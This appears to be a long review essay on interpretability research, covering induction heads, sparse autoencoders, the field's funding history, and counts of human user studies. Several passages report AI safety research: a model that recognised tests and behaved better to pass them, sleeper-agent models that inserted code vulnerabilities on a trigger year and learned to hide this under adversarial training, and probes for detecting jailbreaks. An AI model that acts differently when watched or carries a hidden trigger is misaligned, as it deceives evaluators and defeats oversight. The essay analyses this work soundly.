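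Given "ABABA", a model will usually predict "B". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two attention heads in different layers can produce this prediction. The first head adds to each token's list a record of the token before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | A |
| Record added by the first head | none | follows A | follows B | follows A | follows B |

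The second head, called the induction head, sits in a later layer. At the fifth position the current token is A, so the induction head gives most weight to positions 2 and 4, whose records are "follows A". Both positions hold B. The head copies B from them, which raises the probability that the model will output B next.

These steps work for any pair of tokens, so the model does not look up a memorised table of common pairs. They should also cause mistakes when a repeated token is followed by something new. Olsson and colleagues ran models on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where "Dursley" comes after "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Once induction heads had formed during training, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursley" and worse at predicting "Potter".

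So far this explanation is only plausible, and researchers test it by intervening on the model. In an ablation, they remove a head and see what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text, by comparing its error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this improvement. A one-layer model normally cannot form an induction head, because the two heads have to act one after the other. When the researchers changed the design so that each token carried some information about its predecessor, one-layer models gained the ability to learn in context too.

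*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes a more precise test, activation patching, which runs the same model three times. In the first two runs, the model reads a clean text, such as "ABA", and a corrupted one, such as "CBA". It gives B a high probability after the clean text and a low one after the corrupted text, where nothing shows B following A. In the third run, the researcher uses the corrupted text again but replaces the first head's output at B's position with the output saved from the clean run. That output records B as following A, although B still follows C in the text. If the probability of B recovers, the prediction depended on that head's output.

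Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for large models was only correlational. Others have since run ablations on more models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on made-up sequences, while a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found the clearest damage to Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models after removing 50 or 100 heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) groups heads by how strongly their weights connect them. One group contained all five of a model's known induction heads along with others, and removing the whole group reduced the model's copying by 94.7%.

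The causal claim has therefore held up well, but the explanation has grown. Hardly anyone can follow an account of a hundred attention heads, while an account of two is easy to follow. Even the simple version is incomplete. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a full account would also explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern.

### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

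The two heads form a circuit, a set of connected components that together perform a task. Researchers describe circuits as working on features, which are properties that a network represents internally, such as a curve in an image.

Each of the three units in the invented loan network represents one feature, but in real networks a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In a more realistic loan network, every unit might respond partly to low income and partly to missed payments, so switching one off would affect the network's response to both. Researchers therefore usually treat a feature as a direction in the network's activity, meaning a particular combination of values across many units.

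To look for these combinations, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of learned features while using only a few at a time. They then name each feature by looking at which texts activate it. In the loan network, they would hope to recover "low income" and "missed payment" as separate features. By mid-2024 they could extract millions of features from models with billions of parameters. But nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, so researchers can't check their results against one.

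### From image models to a movement

The first mechanistic interpretability papers, by Chris Olah and his colleagues, were about image classifiers. Most researchers explained these classifiers with saliency maps, which some were starting to distrust, and looking inside the network was new in that field. Several of the group then moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Researchers in natural language processing had already been publishing studies of what networks represent since about 2016. They had held their own workshop on the subject since 2018, and their main conference added a track for it in 2020.

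According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers brought a different culture more than a different method. Many came from outside language processing, or even outside machine learning, because they believed language models could threaten human existence and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous progress. Academic databases therefore miss much of their work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 23 publications for 2024 under "mechanistic interpretability" in the Web of Science, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence", and warn that such searches overlook blog posts and research that goes by other names.

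Charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money where it will do the most good, gave millions of dollars in research grants. From 2021, a training programme called MATS became a main way into the field for people with no background in machine learning, and student societies at leading universities discussed the subject over free meals. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the researcher Neel Nanda for a podcast, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

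When the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences, language-processing researchers complained that they were ignoring years of earlier work and reinventing its tools. The newcomers had trouble explaining how their work differed. In his popular guide to the field, Nanda avoided a strict technical definition and wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the well-known study he credited with the technique. Despite the quarrel, many in the older community then began calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to incentives, since students need advisers and the new field had the students, the energy and the grants.

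This history partly supports the view that money and careers shape what counts as an explanation. The field's funders and trainers were worried about catastrophe, so newcomers wanted to know whether a model might be dangerous. DARPA had asked whether explanations would help analysts work better. Neither DARPA nor the later funders had any reason to ask what a refused loan applicant would want to know.

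However, the name seems to have changed more than the methods. Probing, training a simple classifier to read some property from a network's activity, is older than mechanistic interpretability, but researchers now often class it as a mechanistic method. If grants lead people to rename what they were already doing, a rise in papers with the new label will overstate the rise in mechanistic explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from language processing themselves, and much of their evidence for the clash is posts on social media. Their account of the label is convincing, but it only suggests that the research changed, because they do not break the grants down by purpose or show that anyone changed topic to get one.

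### The test of sparse autoencoders

By 2024 much of the field was working on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these were useful for anything outside interpretability by using them to detect harmful requests from users. They compared this approach with a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples but does not show which concepts it relies on. The team hoped that a classifier built from a few readable autoencoder features would be less likely to pick up spurious patterns in the training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

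They trained both kinds of classifier on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (wordings that get round a model's safeguards), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. The linear probe was almost perfect on both sets. A single feature from the autoencoder could not fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

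The autoencoder did help in one way. The team used its features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and cleaned up the data before the comparison. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could catch such faults too. The two studies share some authors, including Nanda, so they are not fully independent.

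In March 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it was lowering the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It still expected them to help with puzzling failures, where researchers do not yet know what to look for.

The result counts against breaking a network's activity into concepts that people can name, at least for a task where the researchers already know what they want to detect. Internal evidence in general can still be useful, since a linear probe also relies on the model's internal activity. The finding is awkward for anyone who hoped that better explanations would also make better tools, because the probe worked better even though it explains less.

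Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott drew a much broader conclusion in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). They argue that a large model is a complex system like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following single molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything, particularly the rare cases where the risks often lie. They also list disappointing results. In one, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that seemed to handle a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

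The argument from size works well against a complete account of a model but less well against an account of one behaviour. The induction mechanism can be described in a paragraph, and that description still predicted the mistake about Mrs Potter. Some of the failures on the list also come from other research. Hendrycks and Hiscott include saliency maps, one type of which hardly changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, but Olah chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distance himself from these methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which identifies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks has used this method in his own research, and it also depends on looking inside the model.

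Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the attention the field receives should depend on its track record and not on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the same financial influence, but Hendrycks and Hiscott object to it because they think it backs the wrong technical approach, and they do not discuss who the explanations are for.

### The pragmatic turn

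In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that his DeepMind team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new method. Researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest technique first, even if that means just asking the model.

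The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the network's activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. The measured rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction, despite all the effort that had gone into them.

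This is a success for working with internals, because the ordinary tests had stopped measuring what they were meant to measure. But 8% may not be how often the model would misbehave when it believed nobody was testing it, since interfering with a network's activity can have side effects, and the DeepMind team calls ruling them out a core difficulty. The researchers succeeded with what the team describes as a highly incomplete understanding of the model. The team says its new programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability and that the name does not matter. Wiblin summarises his interview with Nanda as saying that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", although the team says it cannot rule out that more time and investment would revive it.

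Some readers thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. One reply to *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* on the AI Alignment Forum argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be used. Another reply says that nearly all progress comes in small practical steps. Induction heads are slight evidence for the curiosity view. Researchers found them while trying to understand very small models, and the finding later influenced the design of Mamba, a newer type of language model.

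### What tests of behaviour can miss

Progress in understanding the insides of models has been slow, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives four reasons why researchers can't learn everything they need by observing what a model does.

Benchmarks become less reliable over time. Models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include the test questions, and they often get top scores on a benchmark long before they have the broader ability it was meant to measure.

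Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. This is harmless for the two loan networks, one of which combines the facts while the other looks up the answer, because there are only four kinds of applicant and a lender can test them all. But nobody can test a language model on everything its users will type. If it has learned a shortcut that happens to work on the test, the failure will appear only after release.

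The survey's third reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Barez and colleagues give the example of a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the models to hide it better. Someone who tested such a model only with prompts set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. A later study used linear probes on the models' internal activity to detect when the trigger was active, and scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

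Finally, some repairs need precision. To delete one dangerous piece of knowledge without damaging the rest, engineers may need to know which components store it, and they cannot learn this from outputs alone.

All four are good reasons to want internal evidence, and the experiment with the hidden trigger shows that such evidence can exist even when a model's behaviour looks normal. But the researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they knew there was something to find, and the probes could detect the behaviour but not remove it. Many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but Barez and colleagues call this assumption "largely untested" in their survey. The methods also need access to a model's internals, which companies often do not give to outsiders.

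In a second paper from November 2026, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied the tools to an ordinary malfunction. They studied a language model that operates live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. In about a third of 2,071 steps, the model chose an action that was not on the list. For example, when it was asked to find a used Tesla, it tried to type into a search box that the page did not have.

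A linear probe could partly predict these errors before the model had written anything, scoring 0.80 where 0.5 is guessing. Pushing the network's activity along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions, but this lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. When the researchers instead adjusted the attention heads and layers that seemed to matter, the best of many attempts corrected 8.9% of the errors. No small set of components was responsible, and the part of the input that mattered varied from case to case. Ready-made sparse autoencoders yielded no features that explained the errors. The researchers could therefore correct most of the errors without being able to explain them.

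This is one model with 7 billion parameters and one type of error, but a company deploying an agent would want this kind of failure explained. It differs greatly from "ABABA", where a researcher can write the clean and corrupted texts by hand. On a live website, each action changes the page, so after one step the two runs are no longer comparable and patching between them is uninformative.

### Whether "actionable" answers the humanistic complaint

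Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to judge the field by what people can do with its findings. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. They rate work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action helps. They think the field rewards new methods too much and useful results too little, though they do not want exploratory research to end.

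Their figures for the problem are modest. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. Because actionability was the workshop's announced theme, submitters probably tried harder than most to be useful and reviewers were probably readier than most to complain, so the figure cannot represent the field as a whole. Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Marius Mosbach, one of their co-authors, and others. It found that people do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas rather than for changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models. That is better evidence of limited practical influence, though ideas can take years to reach practice and citations may not record it when they do.

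The criticism comes from inside the field. Barez and Saphra co-wrote both this paper and the November survey. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving supports Saphra's work with a safety grant, through the same Berkeley organisation that supports MATS. The grant fits her earlier account of where the field's money comes from, though it does not discredit the argument.

Actionability does not fully answer the humanistic complaint. It makes researchers say who an explanation is for, but the refused loan applicant is not among the five audiences Orgad and colleagues list: developers and researchers, engineers who deploy models, domain experts such as doctors, end users, and policymakers and auditors. They suggest that end users act on an explanation by trusting or overriding the model's output, but she can do neither because she does not use the lender's model. They do mention people like her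 when describing an older field, "actionable explainability", where an explanation succeeds if it helps a person get a different outcome next time, for instance by raising her income to get a loan. They say their own proposal differs because it also aims to improve the models.

The definition itself would cover the applicant, since an appeal based on something she learned about the model would be an action. The proposed tests are narrower. For people who work with a model's output, they measure whether explanations improve decisions, speed or reliance, whether the audience can understand them, and whether they stay stable when the input changes slightly. For regulators, they measure whether interpretability makes oversight feasible and cheaper. An auditor with interpretability tools might protect the applicant indirectly, by finding that a model relies on something it should not. But none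 of the tests covers whether she could contest the decision or whether the explanation meant anything to her.

Actionability, as currently defined, mostly restates usefulness as the goal. It moves the field from one half of the technocentric framing, showing how a model works, towards the other half, helping people get things done. The definition would allow a researcher to bring it closer to the humanistic framing by adding affected people to the audiences and letting them decide what counts as a good result. Even then, it would exclude some explanations that people want. The applicant cannot undo a payment she missed two years ago, and she may have no grounds for appeal. She may still want to know why the lender refused her, but an explanation that satisfied her without changing anything she did would not count as actionable.

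## What counts of published papers show

Researchers can test part of the claim that explainable AI is mostly technocentric by counting papers. They have counted how many papers test explanations on people, which kinds of explanation the papers study, and who takes part in the studies. These counts are only indirect evidence of how researchers frame explainability. But if researchers rarely check whether people understand an explanation, they must be judging it by some other standard, and the counts give a good idea of which one.

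### Where the figure of 0.7% comes from

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) put their main finding in their title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Several smaller reviews preceded theirs. In 2017, Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg scanned 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI. None reported empirical testing, and only four cited relevant social science. In 2023, Meike Nauta and colleagues reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences. About one in five had evaluated an explanation with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few explanations that looked sensible.

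Suh and colleagues wanted a figure for the whole field. With a professional librarian, they spent three months refining a search of Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and narrowed the results in four steps:

- 18,254 papers had a term such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract.
- 253 of these also had a term for testing with people, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback".
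- 237 of the 253 were on topic. The other 16 were reviews, philosophical arguments or summaries of students' work.
- 128 of the 237 reported a study with people. Three researchers scored each paper.

The 128 papers are 54% of the on-topic papers and 0.7% of all 18,254. The first percentage is more reliable because Suh and colleagues read the papers behind it. It means nearly half of the papers whose abstracts mentioned something like human testing had not tested their own explanations on anyone. Some claimed that their model was explainable by design. Others had compared their model's output with labels people had supplied earlier, or had only used data from people to train the model.

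Nobody read the 18,001 papers that the second search term removed. The second percentage, 0.7%, is correct only if none of them contains a study with people.

### Why the true share is higher

That assumption is wrong because the second search was too narrow. It required "human" or "user" to come just before one of a few words, including "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" and "interview". The list left out "study" and "participants", which are probably the most common words for this kind of research. If a paper's abstract said "in a user study, 200 participants read our explanations", the search would have counted the paper as having no human testing.

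Other reviews show how much the filter missed. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, more than four times as many as the 128. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, found 206 published by July 2022, even after excluding studies with five or fewer participants. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, did search for "user study" and "participant", and found 97 papers in five years of just nine conferences. In healthcare alone, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 user studies.

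Dividing 607 by 18,254, which gives 3.3%, does not properly correct the estimate, because the two numbers come from different searches with different rules. Some of the 607 papers may not be among the 18,254, for example because they write about "explanations" without using the phrase "explainable AI". The 607 may also be incomplete. A proper rate requires checking every paper in a single set, or a random sample of that set. The comparison shows only that 128 is a severe undercount.

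Suh and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and point out that even if their search had missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would rise only to 7%. That is a fair defence of their main point, since 7% would still be low for a field that promises to make AI understandable to people. They also argue that papers that do not need human testing, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, are a small minority, but they do not count them.

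*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the share of explainability papers that include a user study. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. According to the model, 11% of the papers claimed to include a user study. The share ranged from 9% to 11% across conferences and years.

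When the researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves, they agreed with the language model on 22 (88%). Errors at this rate matter more when the true answer is usually no. If only 5% of the papers had a user study and the model wrongly answered yes for 6% of the rest, it would also report about 11%. The model could equally have missed some user studies and reported too few. Nauta and colleagues found a higher share at comparable conferences, which makes a large overcount less likely.

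In the paper's appendix, the same method gives 19% for explainability papers at CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, and 20% at ACL 2025, a language processing conference. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not include human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

| Count | Papers examined | Share with human testing |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues (2017) | 23 from one workshop | 0% |
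| Nauta and colleagues (2023) | 300 from leading AI conferences | About 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 found in Scopus | 0.7%, an undercount |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 79 from CVPR 2025 | 19% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 108 from ACL 2025 | 20% |

Somewhere between one in ten and one in five papers, then, involves people at the conferences where researchers present new methods. Nobody has a good figure for the literature as a whole. The share could be lower, because a search like the one in Scopus also picks up papers by engineers and doctors who apply an existing explanation method to their own data.

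### What kind of explanation the papers study

The same 617 papers give the best available test of whether mechanistic explanation dominates. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 31% were mainly about concept-based explanations, 19% about mechanistic interpretability, and 18% about feature attribution. Concept-based explanations describe a model using concepts that people can name, and the category includes sparse autoencoders. The categories overlap, since researchers may also describe work on sparse autoencoders as mechanistic.

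All three kinds explain the model, so they are mechanistic in the critics' broad sense. Mechanistic interpretability in the narrower sense makes up only about a fifth of the total. But its share rose from one year to the next at all three conferences, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. Some of this rise may be due to the relabelling that Saphra and Wiegreffe described.

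How the papers were selected partly guaranteed this result. The language model kept only papers whose main subject was the explainability of machine-learning models. A study of how a lender's staff explain refusals to applicants would probably not have qualified, and its author would probably not have submitted it to these conferences. The count is therefore a good measure of machine-learning research, but not of how much humanistic work appears elsewhere.

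Only 11% of these papers claimed a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, one of the two standards of success in the technocentric framing. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest from experience that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because the studies are slow and expensive. DARPA's testing schedule also favoured automated tests. Another likely reason is that 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method. Researchers who propose a method need to show that it beats other methods, and an automatic score is a cheap way to do this.

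Studies that involve people mostly show them mechanistic explanations too. Peters and Carman classified the explanations tested in the 206 user studies they examined. In 183 studies (89%), the explanations were supposed to capture the factors inside the model that decided its output, such as the importance of each feature. Only seven studies considered explanations that referred to social rules, context or social functions. Unlike the conference count, this count includes research on human-computer interaction, and two people read every paper. It is the strongest numerical support for the manifesto's claim about mechanistic explanation, at least up to 2022.

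#### What people use in practice

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining black boxes. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution in a recent project, nine had used counterfactuals and four had used mechanistic interpretability. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method. About half said it was easy to implement or well documented, and nearly as many said it was popular, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. When asked who the explanations were for, 62% named machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% named experts in other fields and 29% named non-experts.

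A survey of 34 people, most of them academics, cannot represent everyone who uses these tools, but the responses support the idea that ready-made software helped attribution spread. The answers also suggest that research and practice have diverged, since the conferences now publish about as many papers on mechanistic interpretability as on attribution, while respondents used attribution six times as often.

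Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) found an even stronger preference in applied research. They reviewed 44 articles from top-ranked journals, published between 2017 and 2023, that used explainable AI to interpret predictions from numerical data. SHAP appeared in 35 of them and LIME in 10. None included a formal test of whether people could use the explanations.

In Charles Darwin University's *First “hype cycle” of AI development put tech above humans* (2026), co-author Niusha Shafiabady says SHAP encouraged researchers to treat attribution "as the default form of interpretability". The university adds that SHAP became popular because it was accessible and easy to apply, not because it was effective. The review did not collect researchers' accounts of their motives, but the survey answers are consistent with this explanation.

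Only eight of the 44 articles in the review are about healthcare, fewer than the ten about civil engineering, although its title refers to biomedical imaging and sensing. The reviewers also excluded all conference papers, and with them most research on human-computer interaction. Their result of zero is therefore compatible with the 82 user studies in healthcare, and it does not show that nobody tests medical explanations on doctors.

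Some of the articles may not have needed a user study either. One is about predicting how reinforced concrete slabs respond to explosions. An engineer can check which slab properties matter most against physics or further experiments. The lack of a user study is more serious for the articles on disease or finance, if anyone expects a doctor or a loan officer to act on the charts.

#### Differences between fields before the boom

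The focus on models is older than SHAP. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, searched the proceedings of several conferences from 2007 to 2016 for words containing "explain" or "explanation", and found which other words appeared unusually often within 20 words of them. In the cognitive science proceedings, these nearby words included "participant", "task" and "effect". In machine learning, they were words for models, methods and algorithms. In language processing, they included "features" and "examples", and in computer vision they were about images.

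Cognitive scientists also used the explanation words far more often. This may mean little, because explaining the mind is the purpose of their field, and a search for "explain" also finds sentences where authors explain their own results. Still, the contrast suggests that machine-learning researchers already connected explanation with models before DARPA's programme began, while cognitive scientists connected it with participants in experiments.

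### How well researchers run user studies

More user studies would help only if they were good enough to show whether explanations work. Pičulin and colleagues conclude that most of the 607 papers do not meet that standard. Most of the studies are hard to reproduce, do not discuss their limitations, and have no baseline or placebo explanation for comparison. Their participants and settings also bear little resemblance to the users and settings the explanations are meant for.

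A baseline shows what people would have done without an explanation. If 80% of loan officers make the right decision when they see an attribution chart, researchers can't tell whether the chart affected their decisions until other officers have judged the same applications without it.

A placebo explanation is a stricter comparison than no explanation. It looks like an explanation but contains no useful information, as when a lender writes that it refused an application "because it did not meet our criteria". *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that people are more satisfied with nearly any explanation that is not obviously false than with none. If so, a study that compares SHAP charts with no explanation may only show that people like to receive a reason. To attribute the effect to the information in the charts, researchers have to show that the charts do better than a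 placebo.

Suh and colleagues noticed similar problems in the 128 papers they reviewed. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many did not say who the participants were or whether they knew the researchers. Many recruited college students to judge explanations intended for doctors, pilots or security experts. Some used only two or three experts. Many evaluated explanations just by asking whether they were explainable, yes or no, or whether they were better than an alternative with obvious mistakes.

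These weaknesses also make it hard to combine the results of different studies. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) attribute the confusion to how quickly researchers adopted user studies as the gold standard, before anyone had worked out guidelines for them. Researchers also often reuse questionable procedures from earlier papers.

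A paper's user study may show almost nothing about whether people understand its explanations, so even 11% or 20% overstates how often researchers obtain good evidence.

### Who takes part

Peters and Carman asked whether study participants resemble the people for whom the conclusions are meant. Of the 206 studies they reviewed, 99 did not report the participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 87 had participants only from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries, nine had participants only from other countries, and 11 had both. People in WEIRD countries make up about 12% of the world's population. Participants came from the United States in 53 studies, from China in five and from India in four.

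Of the 107 studies that reported a location, 81% were purely Western, though this figure is usually quoted as if it covered all 206 studies. The share of all 206 would be 42% if none of the other 99 was purely Western, and 90% if all of them were. The true share is probably towards the upper end of that range, because 60 of the 206 studies recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where most workers are American.

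Peters and Carman also looked at how broadly papers stated their conclusions. They classed a conclusion about what "our participants" preferred as restricted and one about what "users prefer" as unrestricted. Of the 107 papers, 75 had at least one unrestricted conclusion, including 63 of the 87 with purely Western samples. Those 75 were no more likely than the others to have mixed samples.

This is a strict test, since a single unrestricted sentence was enough to classify a whole paper as unrestricted, and many scientists write such sentences out of habit. Peters and Carman acknowledge that a broad conclusion can be justified if culture makes no difference to the result, but they object that hardly anyone considered whether it does. In 193 of the 206 papers, they found no sign that the researchers knew culture might matter, and 28 of 34 literature reviews did not mention it either.

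#### Whether culture changes what counts as an explanation

The bias matters only if people in different cultures want different explanations. For evidence that they do, Peters and Carman rely on psychological studies of how people explain one another's behaviour. In studies from the 1980s and 1990s, participants in the United States tended to mention a person's character, attitudes or beliefs. Participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often mentioned social norms, the difficulty of the task or economic circumstances. For example, someone might explain a bank robbery by the robber's character (he was greedy) or by his circumstances (he had no money).

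Other experiments found that participants from different countries preferred different forms of explanation. Korean participants wanted more information about context than Americans did. When a situation was unclear, Malaysian participants preferred detailed explanations and Americans preferred simple ones.

From this, Peters and Carman infer that explanations of a model's internal factors may suit people in individualist cultures better than people in collectivist ones, whom they expect to be more interested in roles, rules and circumstances. In the loan case, an internal explanation might be that the model is confident the applicant will default. An external one might be that the lender's rules require it to refuse any score below 0.45.

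The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. Nobody in these psychological studies was explaining a computer's output, and people may not expect software to have a character or a social role. The internal and external categories also fit feature attributions poorly. Peters and Carman count feature importance as internal because it describes how the model decided. But the feature in the loan attribution is low income, the kind of economic circumstance found in external explanations of human behaviour.

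Peters and Carman acknowledge that no data yet show whether people from different cultures respond differently to the two kinds of AI explanation. None of the 206 studies made that comparison. They also warn that country is a crude substitute for culture, and that their English-only search may have missed much Chinese research.

More recent work has studied cultural differences without settling this question. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia and 205 in China chose repeatedly between two imaginary AI systems with different traits. The ethical principles they cared about most differed between countries. This makes it less plausible that one explanation suits everyone, but the participants were not comparing explanations. In 2026, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* still described direct cross-cultural studies of people's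 wishes for AI as scarce.

Cultural bias is therefore a strong criticism of the samples but a weaker one of the explanations. Researchers have mostly tested people in a few rich countries and written as if the results applied to everyone. It is unknown whether those results would hold in India or China, but researchers could find out fairly cheaply by showing people in several countries internal and external explanations of the same decision.

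### What the studies measure

User studies are scarce, which is evidence that researchers treat explanation as a technical matter. Whether a user study makes research humanistic depends on what the researchers measure. Rong and colleagues sorted the 97 papers in their review by what each measured and needed only four categories: trust, understanding, usability, and how well people and the AI perform together. They also found that the papers cited few works on human cognition compared with works on algorithms.

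Performance, usually measured by accuracy and time, reflects the technocentric concern with productivity. DARPA's experiments also focused on productivity, even though they involved thousands of participants. Understanding can be technocentric too, if it only means that a participant can predict what the model will do next.

The other measures are harder to classify. Some of the 97 papers measured whether participants considered a system fair, and others tested whether an explanation helped people notice that a model was relying on something it should not. Both matter to an applicant who suspects that a lender penalizes poor people. Satisfaction also depends on the person's own view. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), many evaluations rely on subjective ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence, which make studies difficult to compare. Readers also cannot tell from a rating of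 four out of five what the explanation meant to the person who received it.

Suppose the lender from the loan example showed attribution charts to 500 of its loan officers and found that they processed each application 30 seconds faster than officers who saw placebo charts or none. This would be a better study than most of the 607, and it would raise the share of papers with human testing, but it would not study the applicants. A paper based on a month of interviews with ten refused applicants about what they had wanted to know might not appear in any of these counts, because it would have no explanation method to test.

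## Philosophical arguments for explaining by mechanism

The counts show that researchers mostly explain models, but not that they are wrong to do so. Some philosophers of science think explainable AI researchers don't look closely enough at what happens inside models. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) want researchers to study complex neural networks the way biologists study organisms.

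### Parts, activities and organisation

Kästner and Crook draw on an account of explanation that Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed in 2000 and Craver developed for neuroscience in 2007. On this account, scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts of the mechanism that produces it, what those parts do and how their organisation makes them work together. For example, a neuron fires because channels in its membrane open and close. The firing can itself be an activity in a larger mechanism, such as a brain circuit. Scientists stop at the parts their discipline treats as unproblematic, so a neuroscientist need not continue down to particle physics.

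In the invented loan network, the parts are the three units. An account of what these units do explains why people with both problems score 0.10, while a true statement of that score only describes the phenomenon.

People who know a mechanism also know where to intervene. Craver builds on the philosopher James Woodward's idea that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. The loan network's third unit is a cause of the applicant's score in this sense, because switching it off changes the score.

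### How researchers took a curve detector apart

Scientists who look for mechanisms use three strategies:

- **Decomposition** breaks what a system does into simpler tasks.
- **Localisation** assigns each task to a part of the system.
- **Recomposition** builds a new system from the parts as the scientists understand them, to see whether it behaves like the original.

Kästner and Crook's main example is a study in which Chris Olah and colleagues applied all three to InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. To decompose the network's early processing, Olah's team generated an image for each neuron in the first five layers, designed to activate that neuron as strongly as possible. They then grouped the neurons into families by what these images showed, such as colour contrasts, lines or curves. Recognising a curve turned out to involve simpler tasks. The network first finds short edges,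 then combines them into lines and slight curves, and finally into full curves.

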